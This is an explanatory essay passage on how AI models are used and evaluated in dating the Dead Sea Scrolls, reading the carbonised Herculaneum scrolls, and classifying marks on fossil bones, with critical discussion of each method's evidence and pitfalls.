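The Groningen team looked for reference dates by testing the scrolls' skin and papyrus. Radiocarbon dating measures how much radioactive carbon is left in organic material, an amount that falls with age. Laboratories had dated some scrolls this way in the 1990s, but scholars in the 1950s had treated many fragments with castor oil to make the ink easier to read. The modern carbon in the oil makes a sample look younger than it is, and the older cleaning methods did not remove all of the oil.

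The team sampled 30 manuscripts, washed the samples in solvents and obtained 26 usable dates. As a check, they included a papyrus whose text gives a year corresponding to AD 71/72, without telling the laboratories which sample it was. Its radiocarbon range was 45 BC to AD 85, with a small chance of AD 95–110. The main range includes the true date, but it spans about 130 years and would still have included that date if the method were off by ten years.

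The amount of radiocarbon in the atmosphere has varied, so a single measurement can fit two periods. 4Q114, a fragment of the Book of Daniel from Cave 4 at Qumran, dates from either 355–285 or 230–160 BC. In the preprint's table, 17 of the 26 results include a separate range that begins in the fourth century BC or earlier, although in some that range has a low probability.

Where a result had two peaks, the team used palaeography to choose one, cutting the probability curve at a low point between the peaks and keeping the part that suited the handwriting. Most palaeographers would probably agree with these choices, since few would put a Hasmonaean hand in the fourth century. Popović and colleagues otherwise avoided using palaeographers' dates as labels because they consider them too uncertain. But because they used palaeography to choose between peaks, neither the selected ranges nor Enoch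 provides independent evidence against the earlier dates.

### Why the team chose a small model

Deep neural networks are the usual choice for images today, and the team had used them in other work. The team rejected a deep network for predicting dates because they had only 24 dated manuscripts to train it on. A straight line has two coefficients, so at least two points are needed to determine it, while a deep network has hundreds of thousands of coefficients or more. With so few examples, a network can fit the training data in countless ways, most of which will fail on a new scroll.

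Enoch's developers used a method with few coefficients and trained it only on scrolls. They could have started with a network already trained on other pictures, but they expected palaeographers to object if photographs from another place and period influenced the dating. They describe Enoch as transparent and interpretable through its "explainable design".

### From photograph to date

Enoch uses one deep network, BiNet, to prepare the images. BiNet separates ink from background, turning each photograph into black strokes on white. This removes the colour and texture of the animal skin, which could otherwise act as spurious cues. A palaeographer cannot follow BiNet's calculation but can compare its output with the photograph and see where it has lost a stroke or marked a crack as ink.

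The team then divided the images into sections, most of them containing 150–200 letters. This produced 75 images from the 24 manuscripts. For each image, a program makes two sets of counts:

- **Letter fragments.** A Kohonen map, a simple kind of neural network, arranges typical pieces of letters on a chart so that similar shapes are neighbours. The program counts how often each shape occurs in the image.
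- **Stroke angles.** At points along the edge of the ink, the program measures the directions of the two short stretches of edge that meet there. It counts how often each pair of directions occurs, which captures how sharply the scribe's strokes bend.

The program joins the two sets with suitable weights and reduces them to 20 numbers by principal component analysis. Each of these numbers, z₁ to z₂₀, is a weighted mixture of the original counts, and together they keep as much as possible of the variation between images. The last step is Bayesian ridge regression, which in its standard form estimates the date as a weighted sum:

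date = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₂₀z₂₀

This formula has 21 coefficients for 24 manuscripts, so an ordinary fit could reproduce the training dates almost perfectly and still be useless for other scrolls. Ridge regression reduces this risk by penalising large weights. It minimises the squared errors over the training images plus a penalty:

Σ (yᵢ − dateᵢ)² + λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₂₀²)

Here yᵢ is the label of image i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Bayesian version starts from the assumption that the weights are probably small and updates it with the training data. This gives a spread of plausible weights, and therefore of plausible dates. The team took the labels from the radiocarbon probability curves so that the training would account for the uncertainty of those dates. They also added slightly distorted copies of the images, partly to balance the periods.

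A palaeographer could check the final sum with a calculator but would not know what z₇ means. The team could go some way towards fixing this, because principal component analysis also uses weighted sums. If vₖⱼ is the weight of letter fragment j in component k, the effect of that fragment on the date is:

effect of fragment j = w₁v₁ⱼ + w₂v₂ⱼ + … + w₂₀v₂₀ⱼ

With these values, the team could show palaeographers which pieces of letters make a date later or earlier. Palaeographers would have to interpret the values carefully, since pieces that tend to occur together share their effect. The stroke angles would still be difficult to interpret, because palaeographers don't describe handwriting by counting pairs of directions. Enoch's calculation is therefore easier to follow than Ithaca's, but it does not by itself provide reasons that a palaeographer could debate.

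### Two scribes in the Great Isaiah Scroll

An earlier study by the same team gave palaeographers more evidence to inspect. In *Artificial intelligence based writer identification generates new evidence for the unknown scribes*, Popović, Dhali and Schomaker (2021) asked whether one person had copied the Great Isaiah Scroll, whose 54 columns are in a nearly uniform hand. They used counts of letter fragments and stroke angles similar to Enoch's, but no dates. When they plotted each column as a point, the columns from the scroll's two halves fell into separate areas, with column 29 as an outlier.

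A second researcher, who knew only that a change of hand was suspected, used a different set of letter fragments. For each column, the researcher found the columns with the most similar writing and calculated their average position in the scroll, then fitted a curve to these averages. One estimate put the change between columns 27 and 28, and others ranged from about column 26 to column 30.

The team also made heatmaps for the palaeographers, showing the average shape of each Hebrew letter in different parts of the scroll. Palaeographers can use them to judge for themselves whether the letters differ. Unlike saliency maps, the heatmaps don't depend on the model's calculation, so they cannot explain its output.

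The scroll itself supports a break at this point. Column 27 ends with a three-line gap, a new sheet begins at column 28, and the spelling differs in the second half. A single scribe who resumed work after an interval, perhaps with a different pen, could also have left a gap and a change in the strokes. The different spelling might then come from the manuscript being copied. Enoch later dated sample columns from both halves to 180–100 BC, so if there were two scribes, they may have worked at about the same time, but this result can't rule out an interval of ten or twenty years between the halves.

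### An average error of about thirty years

The team first tested Enoch by training it on 62 of the 75 images and having it predict dates for the other 13. Its predictions overlapped the radiocarbon probability curves by 85 per cent. But the test images came from manuscripts that were also in the training set, so Enoch could have dated them by matching the same scribe's handwriting, a form of data leakage.

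In the stricter leave-one-out test, the team removed one manuscript, trained Enoch on the rest, predicted the missing date, and repeated this for each manuscript. The mean absolute error was 30.7 years, or 27.9 if small secondary peaks in the radiocarbon curves are ignored. The team compared this with Ithaca's average of 29.3 years, but the two figures are not comparable because Ithaca's counts any date within the scholars' range as correct. *A New Framework for Error Analysis in Computational Paleographic Dating* (2024) reports that an early attempt to date Greek papyri from images with a neural network was off by more than a century on average. Errors also depend on how many centuries the material covers, so the ratio between that error and Enoch's does not measure how much better Enoch is.

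A better comparison is a program that dates every training manuscript to 150 BC, which would miss the midpoints of the main radiocarbon ranges by about 60 years on average. Enoch's error is roughly half that, so it does extract information from the handwriting. But a few late manuscripts account for most of the 60 years. For manuscripts centred before 50 BC, the constant guess is off by only about 30 years, which is close to Enoch's overall error. This comparison is rough because the team did not measure error from midpoints. Enoch may also do better on the early manuscripts than its overall average suggests, since it dated several late ones too early. Most of the historical claims concern the early manuscripts, and the team could show whether Enoch beats the constant guess on them by reporting its error for that group separately.

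On average, Enoch's range starts 6 years later than the radiocarbon range and ends 38 years earlier. Some narrowing is expected, because the team compared a 95 per cent range for radiocarbon with a 68 per cent range for Enoch. But the range narrows more at the late end, which puts its middle about 16 years too early. This small bias favours the team's conclusion that the scrolls are older than scholars thought.

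The University of Groningen's press release *Dead Sea Scrolls older than previously thought* (2025) describes Enoch as more precise than direct radiocarbon dating for 300–50 BC. Enoch's date ranges for that period are narrower, and a regression over many manuscripts can average out random errors in single measurements, but not an error that all the measurements share. No dated manuscripts from those centuries are available to show whether the narrower ranges are right.

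### Who decided that a date was realistic?

The team then applied Enoch to 135 scrolls without radiocarbon dates. Palaeographers judged 107 of the predictions (79 per cent) realistic, 13 too old and 11 too young, and could not decide on 4. PaleoJudaica (2025), a blog on ancient Judaism, quotes a press report that described Enoch as "79% accurate". Nobody knows the true dates of these scrolls, so the figure measures agreement with the palaeographers.

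The palaeographers were among the article's authors. The team called this step an expert validation in the preprint, but in the published version they call it an evaluation, describe it as exploratory and disclose who the judges were. Even a careful judge may find a date more reasonable after seeing that a model produced it. Outside palaeographers could reduce this problem by writing down the date range they would accept for each scroll before seeing Enoch's estimate.

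The score may also underestimate what Enoch can do. The team had straightened and arranged the training images by hand, but prepared the images of the 135 test scrolls less carefully. They suggest that poor images may explain some of the 28 failures. They could check this by preparing those images properly and running Enoch again.

To show that 79 per cent was not luck, the team divided the years from 300 BC to AD 200 into 20 periods of 25 years, so that a random guess would be right 5 per cent of the time. This baseline is too low, because Enoch's estimate for the Isaiah Scroll alone covers 80 years and the palaeographers did not have to choose a single 25-year period. If they accepted any date within a 100-year window, random guesses would succeed about 20 per cent of the time. Guessing 150 BC for every scroll could do better, because palaeographers already date the handwriting of many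 scrolls to around that time.

The published significance test is also miscalculated. The team report a p-value of 4.44 × 10⁻¹², the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance alone. That figure matches a two-sided binomial test with a 50 per cent chance of success, although the team explain that the task is not a 50/50 decision. With their stated 5 per cent chance, 107 successes in 135 give a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹¹. The error makes the result look less extreme, so it does not inflate the claim. But neither percentage estimates how often the judges would have accepted a poor model's dates. The team could measure that by shuffling Enoch's dates among the 135 scrolls and asking the same palaeographers to judge them blind.

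### Daniel and Ecclesiastes

The most widely reported results concern two biblical fragments. Popović and colleagues write that their work establishes both as the first known fragments of a biblical book from the time of its presumed author. The evidence for the two is quite different, but some press reports merged it. For example, *Nova técnica revela idade dos Manuscritos do Mar Morto*, in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, credits the date of the Daniel fragment to radiocarbon and Enoch together.

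| | 4Q114 (Daniel) | 4Q109 (Ecclesiastes) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the date | Radiocarbon | Enoch |
| Estimated date | 230–160 BC, after the choice between two peaks | Third century BC |
| Usual date of the book | 160s BC | Late third century BC, tentatively |

The date of 4Q114 comes from radiocarbon and does not depend on Enoch. The radiocarbon range overlaps the 160s but also includes the sixty years before them. If the author finished Daniel in the 160s, a copy from that decade is possible, but narrowing the date that far relies mostly on the literary argument.

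The date of 4Q109 rests only on its handwriting, and Enoch was trained on very few third-century examples. 4Q70, a copy of Jeremiah, is the only manuscript in the preprint's table whose main date range falls largely in that century, apart from the second peak of 4Q52, a copy of Samuel. The team added 4Q52 only in some of their supplementary tests. However, ridge regression tends to pull estimates towards the middle of the training dates, so the handwriting must differ considerably from the average to produce such an early date. Radiocarbon dating 4Q109 would directly test Enoch where it has the least training data.

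### The scripts and the movement behind the scrolls

Nine of the 26 radiocarbon ranges do not overlap the traditional palaeographic dates, and most of the radiocarbon ranges are older. Brent Nongbri, who studies the dating of early Christian manuscripts, considers these measurements more important than the AI experiments (*New Radiocarbon Analysis of the Dead Sea Scrolls*, 2025). He blames part of the mismatch on Cross's narrow date ranges. Cross gave some styles as little as 30 years, less than the working life of some scribes known from Egypt. With ranges of a century, more of the traditional dates would agree with the radiocarbon dates.

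The radiocarbon results still support the broad order of Archaic, Hasmonaean and Herodian hands. But they show that Hasmonaean hands could date from the first half of the second century BC, before the dynasty's kingdom expanded, and their dates for Herodian hands range from the second century BC to the second century AD. The university concludes that the two styles coexisted from the late second century BC, whereas most scholars had thought the overlap began in the middle of the first century BC.

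If that is right, it also limits how well Enoch can date scrolls. Two scribes working in the same year, one in each style, would leave very different counts of letter fragments, so a single weighted sum would tend to give their scrolls different dates. The longer the styles overlapped, the less precisely any method based on handwriting can date one scroll.

Historians also disagree about whether the religious movement behind many of the scrolls began in the second or the first century BC. Enoch gives second-century dates for 1QS, a copy of the Community Rule, and for 4Q163, another text that scholars associate with the movement. If members were copying their rules in the second century, the movement must already have existed. Independently of Enoch, the team also radiocarbon-dated another copy of the Community Rule, 4Q259, and a copy of the Damascus Document, 4Q267. Both most likely date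 from about 210 to 100 BC, with a small chance of a date around 70–55 BC. These dates make a second-century origin more likely but do not completely rule out a first-century one.

The team gave Enoch 4Q319, which has its own catalogue number but belonged to the same scroll as 4Q259, a manuscript in the training set. The AI specialists did not know this at the time. Enoch's estimate for 4Q319 was similar to the radiocarbon range of 4Q259. This shows that Enoch gives similar dates to similar writing, which it would have done even if the date of 4Q259 were wrong.

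The older dates also affect the common view that the Hasmonaean kingdom encouraged literacy and copying. 4Q30, a copy of Deuteronomy, has a main radiocarbon range of 235–165 BC, which ends before the kingdom's rise in the mid-second century BC. A few such manuscripts show that scribes were already copying literary texts, but historians would need dates for a representative sample of the scrolls to tell whether copying increased later.

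### Elgvin, Nongbri and the early Daniel

Travis Williams, a religious studies scholar outside the team, called the first results "nothing short of groundbreaking" in a comment repeated in Smithsonian magazine's *The Dead Sea Scrolls Changed Our Understanding of the Bible*. The scrolls scholar Torleif Elgvin was more critical. In a comment on Nongbri's blog, he reproduced objections he had sent to Dhali about an earlier version of the article. He accepts that late Hasmonaean and early Herodian hands overlapped and considers this very important, but he suspects that the radiocarbon dates are generally too old because of uncertainties in calibrating samples from the Levant. He also wants the team to state more clearly how uncertain dates around 200 BC are.

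Elgvin's main example is 4Q114, a fragment of Daniel. He argues that Daniel was finished no earlier than the late 160s BC and that this fragment is a later copy, so he calls a date of 230–160 BC impossible. His argument relies on the date of the book, so it does not depend on Cross's handwriting sequence. But the disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because a copy made a few years after the book was finished would fall at the end of the range or just outside it, and a 95 per cent range is expected to miss the true date in about one case in 20.

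Nongbri replied that the team had used IntCal20, a newer calibration curve that is said to correct at least part of the regional problem. Elgvin then pointed to an early Quran manuscript for which laboratories had obtained conflicting dates. Nongbri answered that the measurements for that manuscript differed by up to 92 radiocarbon years, while those for 4Q114 differed by only 24. He listed three ages for 4Q114: 2182 ± 24, 2158 ± 20 and 2168 ± 15 years. The third is the weighted average of the other two, so the comparison involves only two measurements, which agree well within their margins of error.

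Close agreement rules out a large random error in the measurements, but not a shift that affects every sample equally. If every label were 30 years too old, training would lower Enoch's w₀ by 30 years and leave the other weights unchanged, so every prediction would also be 30 years too old. The leave-one-out test would not detect this, because it compares the predictions with the same shifted labels. In reply to a similar worry, Popović and colleagues say that Enoch dates unseen manuscripts by their handwriting and could have given any date from 300 BC to AD 200. That supports their claim that Enoch responds to style, but Enoch's older dates still do not independently confirm the radiocarbon results. Measurements of several securely dated skins or papyri from the second and first centuries BC, including some from outside Judaea, would test for a shift much better than the single papyrus from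 AD 71/72.

Formal discussion has been slow to develop. The University of Groningen's entry for *Dating ancient manuscripts using radiocarbon and AI-based writing style analysis* lists five citations in Scopus, an index of scholarly publications. The team has begun a five-year project that will analyse about 250 samples of parchment, papyrus and ink. The project mainly aims to find out where scribes produced the scrolls, according to JNS's *AI, chemistry research project aims to uncover origins of Dead Sea Scrolls*.

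The Daniel date also figures in a religious argument about when the book was written. Some readers hold that Daniel wrote it in the sixth century BC and that it contains genuine prophecy, whereas most critical scholars date its final form to the 160s BC, after many of the events it describes. PaleoJudaica's *Still more on the AI redating of 4QDanielc* (2026) discusses an article in the magazine *World* that presents the new AI technique as possible support for biblical apologetics. The blogger at first accepted that Enoch had redated the fragment, but added a correction the next day that the date came from radiocarbon.

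Neither method could show that Daniel is a sixth-century book. A manuscript's date shows only that its text existed by then, and a range of 230–160 BC fits a text finished in the 160s or one finished centuries earlier. A secure date before about 170 BC would be a serious problem for the usual view, at least for the chapters in the fragment, but the present range extends to 160 BC.

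## Reading the sealed Herculaneum scrolls: when the model's output is the evidence

The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 buried a villa at Herculaneum and carbonised its papyrus scrolls, which form the only large library to survive from the classical world. Hundreds are still rolled up because opening them by hand risks destroying them. Since 2023, participants in the Vesuvius Challenge, a donation-funded contest and research project, have read parts of several closed scrolls from X-ray scans.

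Researchers can't check a reading of a sealed scroll by looking at the page, whereas an epigrapher who doubts one of Ithaca's restorations can examine the stone. The scribes mostly used carbon-based ink, and the papyrus has since carbonised, so the two look almost the same in a scan. A model predicts where the ink is, and papyrologists read the prediction. The model's output is therefore the main evidence for the text, and researchers have had to look for other ways of checking it.

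### From an X-ray scan to Greek letters

*Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus* (Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of the procedure. The team made three-dimensional X-ray images of whole scrolls at a particle accelerator in Grenoble. Each image consists of cubes, called voxels, 2.4 thousandths of a millimetre wide.

The papyrus appears in these images as a tightly wound spiral with bends, breaks and places where neighbouring turns touch. One model marks the voxels that probably belong to the written side of the sheet. Software fits a mesh of small four-sided cells to those voxels, and annotators correct errors in the mesh. Another program flattens the mesh with as little stretching as possible and samples the scan at 65 depths on and around it. This produces a thin, flat stack of images in which every point is still linked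 to its coordinates in the original scan.

The ink model takes small blocks of this stack and estimates how likely each point is to carry ink. The first labels came from three fragments exposed in past attempts to open scrolls. Ink stands out in infrared photographs of these fragments, so the team aligned the photographs with the fragments' X-ray scans and trained the model to predict the photographed ink from the scans. Inside the scrolls, ink may leave a faint metallic contrast, a slight relief or a change in texture, in varying combinations. A papyrologist looking at a predicted stroke cannot tell which of these the model responded to.

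### The first word and the 2023 prize

Contestants found the first word by a different route. In August 2023, after hours of looking at flattened scans, Casey Handmer described a cracked texture that seemed to form a letter. Luke Farritor, a student, labelled patches of this "crackle" by hand and trained a model on them. He then added the crackle the model found to his labels. Vesuvius Challenge's *First word discovered in unopened Herculaneum scroll by 21yo computer science student* (2023) reports that the model eventually detected traces he could not see himself. These traces spelled *porphyras*, "purple". Papyrologists working separately marked 13 letters in the image, with varying confidence.

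A second contestant, Youssef Nader, then produced a clearer image of the same word. The organisers call this an independent discovery, but they also report that he chose the area because he had seen Farritor's early results. He marked what looked like letters in a faint first image, trained a model on those marks, and repeated the process. His image shows that a second method can recover the word, but it is not a blind replication.

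The organisers describe Farritor as the first person in two thousand years to see a whole word inside an unopened scroll. But Bukreeva, Alessandrelli and colleagues had already claimed, in *Investigating Herculaneum papyri* (2017), to have recovered several long passages of Greek from two closed rolls by flattening their X-ray images. The two claims cannot both be right. Angelotti and colleagues credit earlier work on sealed scrolls only with localised readings. If the 2017 passages were mistaken, people can see letters that aren't there in a noisy scan even without an ink model.

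By the end of 2023, Nader, Farritor and Julian Schilliger had revealed about 5 per cent of the scroll PHerc. Paris. 4, in 15 columns containing more than 2,000 characters. To win the $700,000 Grand Prize, they had to produce four passages of 140 characters each, with at least 85 per cent of the characters recoverable. The text is a previously unknown work about pleasure, and its author, probably an Epicurean, denies that scarce foods are always more pleasant than plentiful ones.

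### Could a model draw letters that are not there?

A model that had learned the shapes of Greek letters might turn a smudge into a plausible letter, much as Ithaca fills a gap using patterns in language. Papyrologists would then mistake letters the model had produced from its training data for ancient text.

The main safeguard is the small size of the model's input. For PHerc. 1667, the ink model processes a square of papyrus about 0.6 millimetres wide at a time. Vesuvius Challenge's *Finally letters in Scroll 4* gives the height of that scroll's letters as 5–6 millimetres, so each square covers only about 1 per cent of the area of a letter. The model can learn what part of a stroke looks like, but not that an upright and a loop make a rho. Its developers also gave it no Greek texts. Random false marks would look like stains and would be very unlikely to spell out grammatical Greek over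 several lines. Any Greek in the image must therefore come from the scroll or from the people who made the labels and read the results.

Invented letters are more likely to come from the training labels. Each small square of papyrus has its own pattern of fibres and cracks, and a large network can memorise which patterns an annotator marked as ink. If the annotator marked a letter that wasn't there, the trained model could reproduce it piece by piece in the same spot, however small its input window. Vesuvius Challenge's *Open Prizes* therefore forbids contestants to submit predictions for areas used in training. It also warns that larger input windows make it easier for a model to invent letterforms, and asks for tests on held-out areas where the ink is known.

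Agreement between teams provides another check. In 2023, several contestants' models produced very similar images of the same columns, despite having different designs and labels. Vesuvius Challenge (2024) also reports that its technical reviewers reran the winning code and obtained similar images. These results make it unlikely that the text came from cheating or from a quirk of one network. But the contestants had published code and ideas throughout the competition, and their models all used the same scan and the same flattened surfaces.

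Researchers can check a model's ink predictions on the opened fragments against photographs of those fragments. These checks are weaker evidence of how well the model works inside a scroll, because the models that did best on fragments in 2023 at first found nothing in the flattened sheets. Nader had to adapt one before it worked there.

None of these safeguards deals with ink that a model misses, so a blank area in a prediction may not be blank on the papyrus. Contestants have detected no ink where the title of PHerc. Paris. 4 should be, and the organisers suggest that the scribe may have used a different ink there. Missing part of a letter can be worse than missing all of it, because a Greek capital Α or Δ without its horizontal stroke looks like Λ.

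In 2025, Marcel Roth and Micha Nowak won a prize for revealing the end-title of PHerc. 172, a scroll in Oxford. It was the first title recovered from a closed scroll. The Herculaneum Society's *$60,000 First Title Prize Awarded* gives it as Philodemus, *On Vices*, Book 1, "though just possibly Book 4". Greek scribes wrote 1 as Α and 4 as Δ, so the book number depends on the position of one short line. According to The Past's *Herculaneum Scrolls*, scholars had believed that Book 1 was about flattery, which does not seem to match the rest of the text. Reading the letter as Δ would remove the conflict, but the conflict is not itself a reason to read it that way. A sharper image would be better evidence. The scroll's contents may also help, since the University of Kentucky reports that researchers have recovered more than 70 columns.

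### Real letters in the wrong order

Even a completely accurate ink model can produce a false text if the traced surface is wrong. Where two turns of the scroll touch, the traced surface may jump from one to the other, an error Angelotti and colleagues call a sheet switch. The left half of a line would then come from one column and the right half from another, perhaps 5 or 10 centimetres away on the unrolled papyrus. Every ink model run on that surface would reproduce the mistake, so comparing their outputs would not reveal it.

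The first model in the procedure cannot prevent this by itself. Its developers scored it with the Dice coefficient, which compares the set of voxels the model marked, A, with the set that annotators marked, B:

Dice = 2 × (voxels in both A and B) / (voxels in A + voxels in B)

The model scored 0.308 for the papyrus surface, where 1 is a perfect match. This understates its accuracy, because the surface is so thin that a small shift removes most of the overlap, and because the annotators' marks were only approximate. Even so, people had to spend about 25 hours on each of the 31 turns of PHerc. 1667, or roughly 775 hours in total.

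The writing helps to reveal bad tracing. The Vesuvius Challenge's *New Prizes and an Update on Progress* recommends looking for well-defined columns and continuous, evenly spaced rows. A jump in the trace partway through a line would usually break some letters or shift the rows. A jump at a damaged patch would be harder to notice, because readers expect a gap there. A papyrologist who restores a few letters across such a gap could produce a sentence that was never in the scroll.

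A second, independent tracing would be the best test. In August 2026, William Stevens won a prize for a method that drops patches of surface whose positions contradict each other. His surface covers about 365 of the 1,231 square centimetres of PHerc. 1667. Running the same ink model on his surface and on the published one would show whether both produce the same text in that area.

### Ink that people can see

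The best evidence that the 2023 text is real comes from a later scan of the same scroll. The contestants had used a scan with voxels about 7.9 micrometres wide, and the later scan's voxels are less than a third as wide. At this resolution, the ink in PHerc. Paris. 4 appears as bright deposits on the papyrus, which anyone can see in a cross-section without using a model.

Angelotti and colleagues then trained a model to find such deposits throughout the scroll. An expert picked out some clearly visible deposits, and a program searched for voxels with similar learned representations. The team projected the results onto the flattened sheet, where the results coincided with the letters from 2023. Vesuvius Challenge's *We read an entire scroll* (2026) calls this an independent confirmation.

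The visible deposits justify that description better than the new model's output does. To remove false matches, the team combined the expert's examples with a second ink detector, trained on ink that annotators had marked on flattened images of eight scrolls, including this one. The annotators' ideas about where the letters are could therefore have influenced both results. A blind test would avoid this. Someone who had never seen the 2023 text could mark bright deposits in the raw cross-sections, and a program could project the marks onto the flattened sheet.

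The result also applies only to PHerc. Paris. 4. In other scrolls, including PHerc. 1667, people often cannot see the ink in the scan, so papyrologists depend much more on the model.

### PHerc. 1667 from beginning to end

In June 2026, the Vesuvius Challenge announced that its team had read an entire scroll, meaning everything that is left of PHerc. 1667. Earlier attempts to open it had removed the outer layers and left a core 8 centimetres high, less than half the height of a full scroll. In *Papyrus scroll burnt to a crisp during Vesuvius eruption deciphered* (Kolirin, 2026), Federica Nicolardi, the papyrologist who leads the reading of the texts, says that scholars gave the scroll a readability score of zero after opening part of it in the 1980s.

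The core contains the lower parts of 22 columns, with up to 12 lines in each. The transcription records only traces for the first four columns. The writing surface covers about 860 square centimetres, and 33 of these have ink that nobody can securely decipher.

The model trained on fragments had found the first letters in this scroll without any labels from the scroll itself. The team then improved the model in five rounds, using three columns. After each round, an expert selected and refined some of its predictions, and these became training labels for the next round. This could reinforce mistakes, because if the expert accepts a false stroke, the model is then trained on it as if it were correct.

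To test the effect of the labels, the team trained five models on the successive sets and applied each to a column kept out of training. More text became visible each time. No photograph of that column exists, so the team judged the images by eye and could not calculate an error rate. The test is still fairly convincing, because a model that had memorised imagined letters in one column could not reproduce them on the different fibres of another. For the three columns used in the labelling, the equivalent evidence would be predictions from a model trained on the rest of the scroll.

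The team could also estimate how often papyrologists misread a letter. It could keep one opened fragment out of training, ask papyrologists to transcribe the model's prediction for it without seeing the fragment's photograph, and then compare the transcription with the photograph to find the proportion of wrong letters.

### How the edition marks doubt

Nine papyrologists, all co-authors of the preprint, worked on the text of PHerc. 1667. They accepted a reading if the mesh followed the papyrus closely, the letters looked the same in repeated images, and colleagues either endorsed the reading independently or agreed on it after discussion. Agreement after discussion is weaker evidence than independent endorsement, because a scholar who has just heard a colleague suggest a word may more easily see that word in faint strokes. In 2023, the papyrologists had read anonymous submissions separately.

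The edition puts restored text in square brackets, as editions of inscriptions do, and a dot under each uncertain letter. The notes list alternative readings, including some that other scholars proposed at a conference in Naples in June 2026. One Greek letter can change what a sentence is about. In column 10, the team prints *deos*, "fear", but a note gives *theos*, "god", as a possible reading.

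A dot records a papyrologist's doubt about the shape of a letter in the image, not the ink model's confidence in the strokes. If the model drew a clear stroke in the wrong place, the editors would have no reason to print a dot, so anyone relying on a particular word should also check the prediction and the flattened scan it was made from.

Some of the uncertainty is about what the Greek means, not about the ink. In column 19, the preprint translates one verb as "instructed/completed", while the project's announcement refers to people who have "strained" themselves "to the utmost" through research and learning. Angelotti and colleagues describe their text as preliminary and plan a separate study with a full commentary.

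### What the attributions rest on

No title survives in PHerc. 1667, and the team does not name an author. The case that it is a Stoic work rests on its subject and vocabulary, especially its discussion of impulse, practical wisdom and moral progress, and on the name Aristocreon in the last column. Aristocreon was a Stoic and the nephew of Chrysippus, one of the school's most important philosophers, whose books are almost entirely lost.

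Some news reports went further. Discover Magazine's *A Herculaneum Scroll Is Readable Again* says that Chrysippus may have written the text. That would matter a great deal. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Have Deciphered the Surviving Fragments of a 2,000-Year-Old Philosophical Treatise*, the classicist Thomas Coward, who is not part of the project, stresses the value of having a source text instead of other writers' quotations and summaries. But the evidence that Chrysippus wrote it is thin. The preprint's translation leaves open whether the text addresses Aristocreon or says something about him. An author who addressed him was probably his contemporary, which would make his uncle Chrysippus an obvious candidate, but a later Stoic could have written a book that only mentions him.

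The researchers first considered whether an Epicurean had written the text to describe Stoic doctrine, because most of the library's known works are Epicurean. Interia's *Zwęglony zwój z Herkulanum odczytany dzięki AI* quotes one of them as saying that they would have classified it as Stoic if it had come from anywhere else. This argument deliberately ignores where the scroll came from, which is relevant evidence. A better argument for a Stoic author is that the writer uses phrases such as "I want to say" and "seems to me" while setting out the doctrine. These phrases suggest someone arguing for a view, although an Epicurean could also have quoted them.

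The team dates the scroll to the late third or early second century BC from its handwriting and its mention of Aristocreon. The mention only rules out a date before his lifetime, so the date of this copy depends mainly on the handwriting. Palaeographers usually compare strokes visible in a photograph, but here a model has predicted where the edges of the strokes are. They would need to know whether the model makes lines thicker or rounder before relying on small differences in style.

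Angelotti and colleagues acknowledge this problem in PHerc. 139, where the predicted strokes are broad, rounded and broken, and show only roughly where the ink is. They read the title as Philodemus, *On Gods*, Book 8. Three letters in the middle of the name are restored, but the surviving beginning and ending fit Philodemus, who wrote many of the library's known works. Phrases elsewhere in the scroll, such as "without providence" and "invisible entities", also fit a book about the gods.

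The book number has less support. Until now, scholars had securely identified only Book 1 of *On Gods*, and the conclusion that Philodemus wrote at least eight books depends on a single numeral, an eta with a line above it. Papyrologists can't check it against the rest of a word, as they could a doubtful letter in ordinary text. Confirmation from a sharper scan of that small area, or from papyrologists who have not seen the proposed title, would make the number much more secure.

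### What outsiders can check

The project has published the scans, traced surfaces, flattened images and transcriptions under a non-commercial licence. The code and trained models are also public. Each full scan is about 20 terabytes, so few historians will rerun the whole procedure, but they can compare a transcription with the flattened images on the project's website.

Outsiders have already found faults in the code and models. The Vesuvius Challenge lists a September 2026 award to Miika Kestilä for fixing a data leak in the code for training three-dimensional ink models. A month earlier, Erwin Nieuwlaar had repaired a published model for PHerc. Paris. 4 that returned blank predictions because its last layer had never been trained. Such predictions would hide real ink. Anyone who suspects that either fault affected a published reading can retrain the model with the corrected code and compare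 the images.

In October and November 2026, contestants won prizes for finding the first letters in five more scrolls, including the words "of this man" in PHerc. 846A. Most contestants for these prizes now use versions of Domenico Russo's ink model. If two contestants who use it find the same letters in a scroll, they may have traced the surface separately, but they have not independently checked the ink.

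## Cut marks and tooth marks on fossil bones: a dispute over accuracy

Scratches and dents on fossil bones are visible under a microscope, but archaeologists disagree about what caused them. Several teams have trained classifiers, models that sort images into categories, to tell butchery cuts from bites or scrapes.

These teams have an advantage over the developers of Ithaca and Enoch because they can make their own training examples. If researchers cut a sheep's leg with a flint flake or feed it to a leopard, they know what made the marks. Researchers dispute how accurately the classifiers identify marks that were not in their training data, and whether success with fresh bones carries over to fossils.

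### What depends on the marks

McPherron and colleagues reported cut marks on bones about 3.4 million years old from Dikika in Ethiopia. If they are right, the marks are the earliest evidence that hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, ate meat. Manuel Domínguez-Rodrigo, who studies how bones are damaged and preserved, and others have argued that the marks probably come from trampling.

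At later sites, the marks help show whether hominins hunted or scavenged. If lions fed first and hominins cut off what was left, the hominins were scavengers. If hominins took the meat and hyenas came afterwards for the bones, the hominins reached the carcass early and may have killed the animal. Tooth marks on hominin bones may mean that hominins were prey.

These arguments all face the problem of equifinality, which means that different causes can produce similar marks. A hoof that presses a bone into sand can scratch it much as a stone flake does. *A comparative bone surface modification database* (2026) traces several long disputes to this overlap, including the one over Dikika, and notes that analysts trained in the same tradition often fail to reproduce each other's identifications. Marks that look the same to an analyst may still differ in details that a model can use, but no classifier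 can separate two causes that leave exactly the same trace.

### From zoo feedings to a classifier

*Computer vision enables taxon-specific identification of African carnivore tooth marks on bone* (Domínguez-Rodrigo, Pizarro-Monzo and colleagues, 2024) uses a reference set of 1,256 images of tooth marks from lions, leopards, hyenas and crocodiles. Keepers at Madrid Zoo left cattle limbs with three lions overnight. Hyenas at a safari park had deer bones for only an hour, because they would have destroyed the bones if given longer. The researchers boiled the bones clean, photographed the marks under a microscope and added images from earlier experiments.

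They split the images at random into 942 for training and 314 for testing. They started from networks already trained on everyday photographs, and the best one identified the right carnivore for 88 per cent of the test marks.

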